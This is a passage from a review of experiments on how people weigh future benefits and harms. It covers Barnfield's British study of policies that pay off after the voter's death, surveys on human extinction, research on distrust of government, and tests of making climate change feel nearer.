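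In the last experiment, some participants spent 30 seconds picturing Mary's illness 200 years from now, including the expression on her face and the sounds she made. They felt as much empathy as people who had read about Mary in the present, while people who read about the distant future without the exercise felt less. But no group did the exercise for a present-day Mary. It may increase empathy for anyone, in which case a gap would reappear if people pictured both sufferers vividly. Coleman and DeSteno didn't test whether the exercise increased donations.

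### Whether extinction is a special case

In all these studies, the later people will exist and need help, but human extinction would also prevent later people from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to test whether the public counts that as a loss. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The step from no deaths to 80% is worse if deaths matter more, but the step from 80% to 100% is worse if the loss of humanity's future matters more, because survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild.

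Among British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% thought the step to 100% was worse. The share rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that survivors could go on to a long future, and to 77% when they described that future as free of war and misery. The American figures were 19%, 39% and 67%. Among people who had made preventing existential risk their main cause, 86% thought the step to 100% was worse without any reminder.

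In one version of the question, which resembles Scheffler's infertile world, the catastrophe killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. Only 47% of the British and 29% of the American participants thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one. Participants may still have been appalled by the end of humanity, as Scheffler predicts, but most did not treat it as a far greater loss than near-extinction. The effect of the reminders suggests that many people hadn't thought about the long run.

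People can want to prevent extinction without any such reasoning, since it would kill everyone they know. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether reducing the risk of extinction was more important to fund than areas such as education, health care and social security. The average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important and 7 much more important. But the question did not specify an amount of money or a date, so respondents could easily have pictured a danger within their own lifetimes. Coleman and DeSteno cite later work by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin, which found that the public considers preventing extinction a priority but does not rank it above every other social problem.

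## Experiments on policies that pay off before or after the voter's death

Barnfield designed an experiment to isolate the effect of a benefit arriving after a person's own death, which neither Cropper's surveys nor Law's studies could do. Each respondent chose between benefits that would arrive before their death and benefits that would arrive after it. He ran the experiment online with 2,405 British adults on 17 April 2023.

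Respondents imagined that the UK government was considering a new policy to save lives. It would pay the whole cost immediately, but the benefits would come later. They read short descriptions of two proposals, picked one, and did this eight times. The proposals varied at random in four ways:

- the total cost, from £10 million to £500 million
- the number of British lives saved, from 500 to 100,000
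- the policy area (security, natural disaster prevention, environmental protection or healthcare)
- the delay before the policy paid off.

About half the respondents saw the delay in years (10, 30, 50, 65 or 100) and had to work out whether they would still be alive. The rest read instead that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it, or long after it.

Barnfield recruited about 800 people in each of three age groups, 20–34, 35–54 and 55 or over, so that for everyone some of the delays in years would end before their death and some after. The weaker hypothesis was that people prefer benefits within their lifetime, and the stronger was that there is a lifetime threshold. Barnfield suggests that people may treat the end of their own life as the rough boundary of their generation and stop identifying with those who benefit after it, so such a threshold wouldn't have to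 come from selfishness.

### When the question mentions the respondent's lifetime

A policy whose benefits came shortly after the respondent's death was 8 percentage points less likely to win than one whose benefits came within their lifetime. A policy whose benefits came long after their death was 14 points less likely to win. Barnfield appears to measure both differences against "within your lifetime", so moving the benefits from shortly after death to long after it would lower a policy's chance of winning by only about 6 points.

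This clearly supports the weaker hypothesis. The evidence for the stronger one is less clear. The difference is in the predicted direction, 8 points against 6, but with 1,168 people making eight choices each, chance could shift that 2-point difference by about 3 points either way. Barnfield's *Supplementary Material* fits a curve to the same answers and describes the two slopes as "almost identical". So any extra penalty for missing the benefits is probably between 0 and 5 points.

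Respondents were about as likely to accept as to reject a policy whose benefits would come shortly after their death. They became more likely to reject a policy only when its benefits would come even later, and that extra delay did not change whether they would live to see them.

### When the question gives a number of years

Barnfield assumed that people live to between 75 and 85. The youngest group would then die between the 50-year and 65-year dates, the middle group between the 30-year and 50-year dates, and the oldest between the 10-year and 30-year dates. The table shows how much support fell over these periods and later ones. The last column adjusts for the periods' different lengths, and the 5-point figure for the oldest group is calculated from the other figures.

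| Age group | Delay lengthens from | Likely to die in between? | Fall in support | Fall per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 50 to 65 years | Yes | 4 points | 2.7 |
| 20–34 | 65 to 100 years | No | 12 points | 3.4 |
| 35–54 | 30 to 50 years | Yes | 7 points | 3.5 |
| 35–54 | 65 to 100 years | No | 10 points | 2.9 |
| 55 or over | 10 to 30 years | Yes | 10 points | 5.0 |
| 55 or over | 30 to 50 years | No | 9 points | 4.5 |
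| 55 or over | 50 to 65 years | No | about 5 points | 3.3 |
| 55 or over | 65 to 100 years | No | 8 points | 2.3 |

Barnfield compares the falls in support without adjusting for the number of years each covers, which makes the evidence against a threshold look stronger than it is. Among the youngest, the 12-point fall after year 65 is three times the fall around their probable death, but it covers more than twice as many years, so the two are close per decade. In the middle group, the fall after death is also larger, but support falls slightly faster per decade around death. In the oldest group, support falls fastest around death and then more and more slowly.

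That could mean the oldest respondents cared about living to see the benefits. It could also be ordinary discounting at a declining rate, as in Cropper's surveys. With about 400 people in each age group, each fall is uncertain by about 4 points either way, so small differences in the last column could be due to chance.

It is safer to compare how different age groups responded to the same change in delay. When the benefits moved from 30 to 50 years away, most of the middle group would live to see the earlier date but not the later one. Most of the oldest group, whose average age was 62, would be dead by either date. If living to see the benefits mattered a great deal, support should have fallen much more in the middle group, but it fell by 7 points there and by 9 in the oldest group. Similarly, moving the benefits from 50 to 65 years away reduced support by 4 points among the youngest, who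 would probably die between those dates, and by about 5 among the oldest, who would be long dead.

Support also kept falling up to 100 years. Greene's account, in which people care less about those who feel socially distant, predicts that the decline will eventually level off. That may happen after 100 years, but there was no sign of it by then.

### How much self-interest could these results hide?

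Because nobody knows when they will die, even a purely selfish person's support would decline smoothly with delay, as an earlier section showed. This complicates the version with years but doesn't invalidate it. At American death rates, a 45-year-old has a 74% chance of being alive in 30 years, an 11% chance in 50, and practically no chance in 65. If the middle group had cared only about being alive for the benefits, about two-thirds of the decline in their support between years 10 and 100 would have come between years 30 and 50, and none after year 65. Their support fell 10 points after year 65, which rules out pure self-interest.

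A small effect of self-interest is much harder to rule out. If self-interest accounted for 5 points of support, only about 3 would disappear between years 30 and 50, which is less than the margin of error.

The version that mentions the respondent's lifetime avoids this difficulty. People know that they will be alive if the benefits come "within your lifetime" and dead if they come "shortly after the end of your lifetime", so any wish to live to see the benefits should show up as a difference between these two options. That wish can't explain why people also prefer "shortly after" to "long after", since they will be dead either way. If whatever explains that second preference accounts for 6 points at each step, self-interest accounts for about 2 of the 8 points at the first step.

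But the two steps may not cover the same number of years. A 60-year-old might take "shortly after" to mean 25 years from now and "long after" to mean 100. If support fell by the same amount every year, it should then fall several times as much over the second step as over the first, so two similar falls would point to a threshold. They wouldn't if support falls fastest in the early years. The version with years leaves it unclear which payoffs come after the voter's death, while the version without them leaves the gaps between payoffs unknown. A question that gave both, such as "in 40 years, about ten years after you are likely to die", would be a better test than either.

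Still, every choice in the version without years reminded respondents that they would die. If people care much more about what happens during their own lifetime, their answers to that version should have shown it.

Barnfield also checked the assumed lifespans using a July 2023 follow-up survey, in which 1,995 of the respondents estimated how much longer they would live. Sorting the policies by these estimates did not substantively change the results. But the answers came in broad bands. Someone who chose "up to 50 more years" might have expected 31 or 49, so the check could still have misplaced a respondent's expected death by a decade or more.

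### Saving British lives is not the same as saving your own

Barnfield concludes that the findings "strongly suggest" that selfish concerns do not drive people's preference for earlier benefits. That goes too far, because each respondent stood to gain very little from the policies. About 68 million people live in the United Kingdom, so a policy that saves 500 of them has roughly a 1 in 136,000 chance of saving any particular person, and one that saves 100,000 has a 1 in 680 chance. A thoroughly selfish respondent would have had little reason to care about most of the policies, even those due in ten years.

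Whether people expect to be alive at the time could matter much more for a catastrophe that threatened everyone. Suppose a policy would certainly prevent a disaster that would otherwise kill half the population. People who expected to be alive at the time would have a one in two chance of being saved by the policy, while those who expected to be dead would have none. Barnfield acknowledges that lifetimes might shape people's views more when a policy affects them directly.

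The experiment is a better test of the idea about generations. Respondents who cared especially about their contemporaries would have had good reason to prefer policies that pay off within their lifetime, even if their own chance of benefiting was small. The results are consistent with at most a modest preference of that kind.

Respondents also did not have to give anything up. Even the most expensive policy, at £500 million, would cost about £7 per person, and respondents did not see that cost as a bill. Because they had to choose one of the two policies, the results can't show whether a distant date would lead people to oppose acting at all.

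The experiment's descriptions were also deliberately abstract. Barnfield points out that a politician opposing a real policy might tell voters that they will never live to see its benefits, an argument the experiment didn't test. He also suggests that whether benefits arrive within voters' lifetimes may matter more when the timing is predictable. A flood defence that will "pay off in 50 years" could prevent damage next winter if the flood comes early, and respondents may have thought of that.

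### The number of lives mattered more than the date

People much preferred saving 100,000 lives long after their death to saving 500 within their lifetime. The number of lives usually mattered more than the date, and to a lesser extent so did the cost. But when the number of lives was the same, they preferred to save them sooner.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to plan for the long term, but the test was easy because the distant policy saved 200 times as many people. If "long after" means a century from now, anyone with a discount rate below about 5.4% a year should choose that policy. Even the median respondent in Cropper's surveys, who valued one life now as much as 44 lives in a century, would have chosen it. A choice between saving 500 lives now and 1,000 in a century would have shown more about how much people discount the future.

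The preference for earlier benefits hardly varied between different kinds of people. Barnfield measured "impartial beneficence", the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, by asking, for example, whether people should give a kidney to a stranger. Those who scored low had about a 59% chance of choosing a policy if its benefits came within their lifetime, 51% if they came shortly after it and 41% if they came long after. The pattern was similar among those who scored high, and it differed little between left and right or between people who think more about the future and those who think more about the past.

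Parents might be expected to mind less about benefits they will not live to see, because their children may enjoy them. The *Supplementary Material* shows what share of the time each group chose a policy with each kind of delay:

| Benefits arrive | Parents | Non-parents |
|---|---|---|
| Within the respondent's lifetime | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Shortly after it | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Long after it | 0.43 | 0.41 |

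Support falls by 16 points from the first row to the last among both parents and non-parents. Among parents, it falls 9 points when the payoff moves from before the voter's death to shortly after it, and another 7 when the payoff moves later still. Among non-parents, it falls 8 points at each step. If love for their children softened the effect of their own death, parents' support should have fallen less than non-parents' at the first step, since many of their children would still be alive "shortly after" they died.

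The people who most strongly believed in treating everyone equally cared no less than others about when the benefits would arrive. This suggests that indifference to other people isn't the main reason for preferring earlier benefits, and that even people with impartial values see some other advantage in them.

### Similar experiments in three other countries

Barnfield largely copied the design of a Japanese experiment by Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald (2021), who found that support for environmental policies fell in a roughly straight line as the delay before the benefits grew to 50 years. They also varied where the benefits went, and support dropped suddenly when a policy would help only people in other countries. This kind of experiment can therefore detect a sharp boundary in people's concern, as it did at Japan's national border. Barnfield removed this boundary from the experiment by telling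 respondents that all the lives saved would be British.

In Finland, Christensen and Rapeli (2021) asked about 830 people to make seven choices each between policies on the environment, infrastructure, health, education and immigration. Benefits due in 5–10 years were as popular as benefits due within two. A delay of 20–30 years made a policy 3.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen, compared with about 19 points for a significant tax increase. Most Finns under 50 would expect to be alive in 30 years, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether people care less about benefits that arrive after their death. But if people cared mainly about living to see the benefits, older people should have objected most to the long delay, and they did not. The drop was statistically significant only among those aged 46 to 60.

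The American evidence comes from an experiment on Social Security, the state pension programme, which Jacobs and Matthews ran in two waves in 2008 and reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012). In the first wave, described in *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), 1,067 respondents read that the programme would run short of money in 5, 10 or 40 years. If the government did nothing, people would then face tax increases of $300 a year and benefit cuts of $300 a year. A reform could prevent this by imposing much smaller tax increases and benefit cuts immediately.

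| Experiment | Country | Delays compared | Effect of the longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Matthews, first wave | United States | 5 and 40 years | 0.10 lower on a support scale from 0 to 1 |
| Christensen and Rapeli | Finland | 0–2 and 20–30 years | 3.7 points less likely to win |
| Sparkman and colleagues | Japan | Up to 50 years | Roughly straight-line decline |
| Barnfield, aged 55 or over | United Kingdom | 10 and 50 years | 19 points less likely to win |
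| Barnfield, aged 55 or over | United Kingdom | 10 and 100 years | 32 points less likely to win |

These effects are hard to compare directly. The American respondents rated a single reform, while the others chose between two policies. The Finnish policies also had seven features, against four in Britain, so each feature was likely to count for less. It may matter more that the Finnish respondents read how likely each policy was to work and the British respondents did not. If people normally treat a distant date as a sign that a policy may fail, stating the chance of success should weaken the effect of the date.

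Half of the fall in American support came between 5 and 10 years, when nearly all the respondents would still be alive. The sample was too small to be sure of that split, but the results show no sign of a threshold at death. Respondents also didn't fully take in the 40-year date. When Jacobs and Matthews later asked when the trouble would start, the median answer among people who had read "40 years" was 20, so many of them were presumably picturing a crisis they would live to see.

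### Do people doubt that governments will keep their promises?

Death accounts for so little of the preference for earlier benefits that most of it needs another explanation. Barnfield suggests that voters doubt long-term policies will deliver, but his experiment did not measure this doubt. Impatience and weaker concern for later generations also remain possible explanations. The evidence that doubt matters comes mainly from Jacobs and Matthews.

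They distinguish two ways a reform can fail. The economy or the population may change in ways that nobody foresaw, and the longer a plan runs, the more can go wrong. Or the reform may work as designed until a later government breaks the promise. If a pension fund grows for 40 years, politicians have ten presidential terms in which they could spend it on something else. Both risks reduce *q*, the chance that money spent now will do what it is supposed to do.

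To test the second kind, they asked respondents whether people in government waste a lot of tax money, some of it or not very much. In the first wave, willingness to pay for the reform among those who answered "a lot" was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale if the crisis was 40 years away rather than 5. Among everyone else, the date made no detectable difference. If impatience were the main cause, it should have lowered support among trusting people too, unless they are also unusually patient.

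However, this result appeared in only some of the comparisons Jacobs and Matthews made. A standard three-question scale of trust in government did not predict how much the date mattered, and neither did separate questions about whether officials are crooked or whether government serves special interests. The question about waste gave a clear result only for willingness to pay the costs, not for their overall measure of support. The 18-point figure comes only from respondents who had read nothing about whether the reform would work. Each of these choices makes sense, because a person who expects waste has a particular reason to distrust a savings plan. But luck becomes a more plausible explanation when researchers try several combinations and only some give the expected pattern.

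The later article used both waves and reached the same conclusion. It also reports a test of whether trusting people had read less carefully and missed the date. They had spent about as long on the text as less trusting people and remembered the date about as well, once other differences were taken into account.

A randomized test is more convincing than a comparison of trusting and distrustful people, who may differ in other ways. Some respondents were therefore randomly assigned to read that carrying out the plan would take little more than bookkeeping. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that this reassurance significantly reduced the effect of timing. In the first wave alone, it had barely changed people's expectations of success and had not reduced the effect, so the evidence that doubt causes part of the discount depends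 on the larger, combined sample. Results were also mixed in Law's experiments, where a message about experts' certainty raised support for protecting future generations in one study but not in another.

The Finnish experiment is harder to reconcile with this account. As expected, Christensen and Rapeli found that people preferred policies that were more likely to work, but the effect of delay did not clearly depend on trust in parliament, politicians and parties. They may have measured the wrong kind of trust, since general trust did not matter in the American study either. They also had only 87 respondents with high trust. Trust may also matter less once people have read how likely a policy is to succeed.

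### Separating doubt from impatience and self-interest

Jacobs and Matthews report little evidence that people rejected the distant reform because they would not live to benefit, but their data make this hard to establish. When they sorted the reasons people gave in their own words, they counted worries about dying before the benefits arrived as impatience and doubts about ever enjoying the benefits as uncertainty. Someone who wrote "I'll never see any of it" might have expected politicians to steal the money or expected to be dead by then, and these two concerns call for different responses.

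Comparing people of different ages offers another check, but a limited one. The 2012 article notes that American life expectancy was then 78, so nobody over about 40 could expect to benefit from a reform that paid off in 40 years. A 45-year-old and a 75-year-old had equally little to gain, which is consistent with the finding that age did not change how strongly people reacted to the delay. But young adults did have more to gain, and an analysis that assumes age has a linear effect could miss a difference between them and everyone else.

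Impatience is also difficult to measure, and the researchers in the Social Security experiment relied on characteristics that tend to go with it. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) measured patience itself in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*. More patient people were more likely to support a local investment with delayed benefits, but were not more likely to support complicated policies aimed at the future. Impatience may therefore matter more when a policy resembles a personal investment than when voters also have to judge whether a large government programme will work.

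Another part of the Social Security experiment suggests that people were not carefully calculating whether the benefits were worth the wait. A fixed benefit is a worse return on today's sacrifice if it arrives later. In one comparison, the implied return was about 15% a year for the 5-year reform and 2% for the 40-year one. Some respondents instead saw benefits that grew with the delay, so the return stayed the same. If people were simply discounting later benefits, the larger benefits should have made them less bothered by the delay, but they had no detectable effect.

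Surveys in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China in 2019 found a similar gap between caring and support. *How much do we value future generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) reports that most people said they cared about future generations, and many said they would accept a somewhat lower standard of living to help them, yet many did not support policies meant to do so. Doubt would explain this gap, but so would the fact that people can tell an interviewer they care without giving anything up.

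If doubt is an important cause, changing who runs a policy should change how many people support it, even if its benefits and dates stay the same. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) make this argument about public investment in general in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*. *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods with their taxes* (Jacobs and Matthews 2015) describes online experiments in which Americans' support for tax-funded investment depended on how much they trusted the institution in charge. For example, people were much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. They were also more willing to pay for education and the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose.

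A trust fund might well be popular even for a project that finishes next year, so these preferences alone do not prove that people discount distant benefits because of distrust. An experiment to test that would need to vary both the institution and the date, and check whether people mind a long delay less when they trust whoever holds the money.

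## Experiments that make climate change seem nearer or further away

Guides to talking about climate change have long told scientists and campaigners to make the threat feel close, for example by showing people floods in their own region instead of polar bears on melting ice. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*, the psychologist Ben Newell notes that the Australian Psychological Society recommends pointing out local effects, such as the growing number of very hot days in a person's town. The advice assumes that people do little about climate change because they think it will harm other people, elsewhere, much later.

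Barnfield and others varied when a policy's benefits would arrive. Researchers testing the advice to communicators instead vary when or where the harm is said to occur, and check whether people who read about a nearer harm do more to prevent it.

### What construal level theory predicts

The academic case for the advice usually draws on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people picture nearby things concretely and distant things abstractly, whether the distance is in time, space, social closeness or likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about celebrating the couple's love, but by the day before, you are thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

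Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, argue that we should expect distance to change what people base their decisions on, not whether they act. In the experiments they cite, people thinking about something near gave more weight to practicalities and other people's opinions, while people thinking about something distant relied more on their values.

Suppose a town asks its residents to pay for a sea wall. They may think about the bill and the roadworks if construction starts next month, but about their duty to future residents if it starts in 20 years. The delay could raise or lower support, depending on whether their sense of duty is stronger than their concern about the bill. The theory could therefore justify making climate change feel distant, at least when the audience cares about the environment and has little money.

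### Large replications of the theory

Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on construal level theory, but most were small. Calderon and colleagues found a median sample of 70 people in the earlier experiments they examined. They repeated a well-known 1998 experiment on time and a 2006 experiment on place, and designed similar ones for social distance and likelihood. In all, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, whose average age was about 22.

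Participants chose between a concrete and an abstract description of everyday actions, such as "planting seeds" or "getting fresh vegetables" for "growing a garden". In the experiment on time, people who imagined near actions chose the abstract description for 9.1 of 19 actions on average, and people who imagined distant ones for 9.4. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The difference for place was 0.04, compared with 0.55 originally, and the difference for likelihood was 0.03. Neither of these two was clearly different from zero. Social distance seemed to make people think more concretely, the reverse of the prediction, but that effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much more positive the abstract descriptions sounded.

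Defenders of the theory say the replication was flawed. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply, cites inattentive participants, people answering in a foreign language, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of creating distance. It also reports a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment, both finding that distance in time makes people think more abstractly. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though, because the estimate in the experiment on time stayed at 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues excluded the people who failed a comprehension question, about a fifth of the total.

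Other large tests have also found little support for the theory. In *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the SIPS conference on improving psychological research, the speakers reported that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate with samples 2.5 times the original size. According to Calderon and colleagues, the preregistered experiment in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, found an effect in the expected direction but much smaller than the original one.

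Distance in time probably has little or no effect on how abstractly people think. But someone could respond to a nearer disaster for other reasons, such as fear for their own safety. The advice to communicators therefore needs direct tests.

### Moving the harm to another place

Many early climate experiments varied the place rather than the date. Brügger and colleagues describe four of them. In one, British participants saw maps and photographs of flooding in the United Kingdom or continental Europe. In two others, people read about climate change on a smaller or larger geographical scale. The closer version did not increase support for reducing emissions in any of these three experiments.

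The fourth experiment, by Scannell and Gifford, was more encouraging. Posters about local harm made people more engaged with climate change than no poster did, while a poster about distant harm made no difference, but Scannell and Gifford did not compare the two kinds of poster directly. The local posters covered forest fires and beetle infestations as well as rising seas, so the type of harm may have mattered more than its location.

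Brügger and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 80 psychology students at a British university read a text about the causes and consequences of climate change that referred three times to either the UK or the whole world. Willingness to act depended more on fear among students who read the UK version, and more on scepticism among those who read the global version. This roughly fits the theory, but the version they read made no significant difference to how finely students sorted 30 climate impacts into categories, a task meant to detect abstract thinking.

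The second experiment also tried to change how afraid people were. The expected pattern appeared when people were compared by how much fear they reported, but not when they were compared by whether the researchers had tried to frighten them. People who report more fear may differ from others in many other ways, so it is unclear whether fear itself caused the pattern.

### Moving the harm to another date

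Wang and colleagues varied the date of a drought in an experiment with 319 students in Perth, Western Australia, in 2015. Most of them watched a video map showing 70 years of declining rainfall in their region. The researchers changed the years on the map so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Each student then received ten $1 coins and could put any number of them in a box for a local conservation charity.

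The date had no significant effect on donations, willingness to behave in environmentally friendly ways, or even how distant climate change felt. If anything, students shown a 2014 date for the drought gave less than the others. But only about 90 students saw each date, so chance alone could shift the difference between two groups by about $1.20. In Coleman and DeSteno's much larger experiment, donations fell by 6% when the benefits were 200 years away. Students here gave $6 on average, so a 6% drop would be only about 36 cents.

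The students who felt closer to climate change gave more, and those who were more sceptical about it gave less. Students who felt distant from climate change were also much more likely to doubt it, so doubt may explain both the distance and the smaller gifts. Wang and colleagues found related patterns in two surveys of just over 200 Australians each, in 2014 and 2016. They call closeness a consistent predictor of environmental behaviour, although in the second survey it no longer predicted willingness to make personal sacrifices.

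In the United States, politics may affect how people respond to the date. Laura Rickard, Janet Yang and Jonathon Schuldt surveyed people in New York State and Singapore about "departure dates", after which a place's climate will be unlike anything on record. Participants read about life in New York City or Singapore after a departure date of 2020, 2047 or 2066, according to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*. American conservatives supported climate policy most after reading about New York in 2066, the nearest place and the furthest date. The date and place mattered less to American liberals.

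That result may be a fluke, since the researchers compared six combinations of date and place in several political groups. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which reading about future consequences made Republicans less willing to act. But a later date could plausibly help, because a sceptic in 2016 might have doubted that New York's climate would be unrecognisable within four years. Rickard also suggests that the 2020 date could cause despair.

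*Discounting or Ideology?*, a 2014 conference paper by Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, reports a similar pattern among 801 Americans recruited online. Some participants read that the world was close to a climate tipping point and needed to cut emissions immediately, within one year or within ten years. Others read no deadline. Some texts argued for a tax on emissions, and others stressed extreme weather. Overall, the deadline did not affect people's willingness to cut their own emissions or their support for an emissions cap or more federal spending on climate change. Political ideology mattered far more. Someone at the conservative end of the political spectrum scored about 1.7 points lower than a moderate on the seven-point scale of support for spending.

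Conservatives were more favourable to spending when the deadline was later. The researchers describe the same pattern for the emissions cap, but that estimate is small enough to be due to chance. They also varied the deadline for cutting emissions, not the date of the disaster. Conservatives may find cuts over ten years less alarming than cuts that start today.

A Norwegian survey experiment, *Attitudes to public spending on environmental risk reduction* (2019), varied time and place separately for both climate change and air pollution. People were somewhat more favourable to spending on either problem when the government could postpone it. For air pollution, they preferred spending in the nearby version, but for climate change they leaned towards the distant one. This may be because cleaning up a city's air mainly helps that city, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever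 it comes from.

The message may also matter more than the date. In *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024), 599 people in China read either a frightening or a hopeful announcement about the hole in the ozone layer, which described changes by either 2028 or 2065. People who read the frightening version thought climate change was about as serious and personally relevant whichever date they saw. Among those who read the hopeful version, the nearer date made climate change seem slightly less serious and less relevant, perhaps because a problem that will soon solve itself needs less attention. But the texts put the loss of ozone at about 18% by 2028 and about 70% by 2065, so the smaller loss may have offset any extra urgency from the earlier date.

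### Why an earlier disaster can be a worse reason to act

In all these experiments, moving the harm closer could both raise and lower support. The reader is more likely to be alive when the harm comes (*s* in the formula), which should increase support out of self-interest. But there is also less time to prevent the harm, which lowers the chance that money spent now will work (*q*) and could reduce support.

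The second effect is large for climate change because the climate responds slowly to changes in emissions. A 45-year-old New Yorker in 2016 would almost certainly be alive in 2020, but cutting emissions in 2016 would do little for the weather four years later. The cuts could make a difference by 2066, but the New Yorker would then be 95. A well-informed person who cared only about their own safety would therefore have little reason to support the cuts, whether the harm was expected in 2020 or 2066. Someone who cared about later generations would have more reason to support them when the harm was further off.

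People may still care whether they will live to see the harm, even if a nearer date fails to increase their support for cutting emissions. A better test of self-interest would measure support for protection that works quickly, such as flood barriers or cooling centres. An earlier disaster would increase the personal benefit of these measures without making prevention hopeless.

### What the reviews of this research found

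*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) challenges the advice most directly. It reviews opinion polls, studies of the link between how distant climate change feels and action, and experiments designed to make it feel closer.

*Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) describes a review of 27 polls, which concluded that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. In 12 of the polls, a consistent majority said that it had begun or would begin within a few years, including in their own country and area. Grist reports that in a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% thought climate change posed a risk to their country within 20 years. Even in 1997, 48% of Americans in a Gallup poll thought it was already happening.

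Poll answers depend heavily on the question. In one survey, 82% of Europeans and 76% of Americans said that climate change affected their everyday lives, whereas in a British poll only 21% said that it had already affected them significantly. The polls are good evidence against the idea that most people see the whole problem as remote, but they don't show when people expect a catastrophe, because a person can believe that climate change has begun and still expect the worst of it after their death.

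In some studies, people who saw climate change as distant did less about it or supported fewer climate policies. Other studies found no link, and some found the opposite. In those, people who expected serious harm to society but little to themselves strongly supported climate policy, especially if they thought the harm would fall on developing countries. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that people act only when they feel personally threatened.

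Van Valkengoed and colleagues also examined 30 experiments. In more than 80% of them, making climate change feel closer did not detectably increase action, so at most five supported the advice to make it feel closer. Counting studies this way can mislead, because a small experiment that misses a modest effect counts the same as a large one that rules it out. Still, a large effect should have appeared much more often.

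Despite this record, only 6% of the guides that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned that the evidence was weak. Van Valkengoed told Grist that the advice might backfire, because people who keep hearing that everyone else sees climate change as remote may feel less pressure to act. Newell suggests that campaigns should instead try to convince people that they can act and that their actions will work, which in the formula means raising *q* rather than changing the date.

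### Weak messages or people who need no persuading?

Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, suggest that the results may also be mixed because researchers have measured different things. They found 84 studies, 51 of them experiments. Some researchers asked about a specific number of years and others about "the distant future". Some asked whether the impacts would be mostly nearby or mostly far away, which is hard to answer for someone who expects them everywhere.

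More than half of the correlational studies that Keller and colleagues reviewed combined several kinds of distance into one score. These scores often include both when people think climate change will happen and whether they think it will happen at all. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax is then scored as seeing it as very distant, so their opposition to climate policy looks like an effect of distance.

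A related problem with the experiments is that a short text may not shift people's views on when climate change will harm them. In construal level theory, distance is a passing state of mind, like picturing a holiday next week or next year, but these views may be much more stable. Keller and colleagues note that attempts to change how distant climate change feels have had varying success. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues tried to make it feel closer both socially and in time, and also found that people's sense of distance responded inconsistently.

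Wang's experiment had both problems. The message was weak because the text after the video always began by saying that climate change was happening now, even when the drought was predicted for 2085. The students also needed little persuading. They averaged 2.2 on a 1-to-5 scale of how distant climate change felt, and 81% believed that humans were causing it.

Weak messages can't explain every null result. In the Chinese experiment, people who read about 2065 rated the change in the ozone hole as 0.85 points further away on a seven-point scale, yet the frightening message was no less effective. But those readers already rated climate change at about 6 out of 7 for personal relevance, so a nearer date could not have raised that score much.

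### A trial in 63 countries

A much larger trial, *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 short messages and exercises among 59,440 people in 63 countries. In the exercise meant to make climate change seem nearer, participants read about recent natural disasters in their own country that climate change had contributed to, and wrote about how climate change affected their community. This strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3%, more than any of the other ten did.

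Support for climate policy rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a child they knew, who would read it as an adult in 25 years. Thinking about later decades therefore does not necessarily make people less supportive. The exercise may have worked because the writers knew the child, and most could also expect to be alive when the child read the letter. A letter to a stranger in 2150 would be a harder test because neither condition would hold.

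The researchers also measured effort by letting participants have trees planted in return for doing a tedious task, searching through pages of numbers. None of the 11 exercises increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. People who had spent several minutes reading and writing may have had less patience for the task, so the reductions don't necessarily mean that they cared less. But stronger beliefs and more support for policy did not lead to more work, even in a sample this large.

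### How distant were the distant harms?

Few of these experiments put the harm clearly beyond the participants' lives, so they are weak tests of a lifetime threshold. The table uses the participants' average or most common age where known.

| Experiment | Latest date | Years ahead | Age by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsen and colleagues | Ten-year deadline | 10 | 50, for someone aged 40 |
| *When a bleak future comes closer* | 2065 | 42 | 73 to 82 for most participants |
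| Rickard, Yang and Schuldt | 2066 | About 50 | 90, for someone aged 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2085 | 70 | 91 on average |

People of the ages shown would be 90 or older by the latest date only in the experiments by Rickard and Wang. Even in Wang's experiment, rainfall declined throughout the 70 years on the map, so students who saw the 2085 version would live through decades of worsening drought. Any gradual harm creates this difficulty, because a change in the climate that peaks in 2085 will already be doing damage in 2060, whereas an asteroid can arrive entirely after someone's death.

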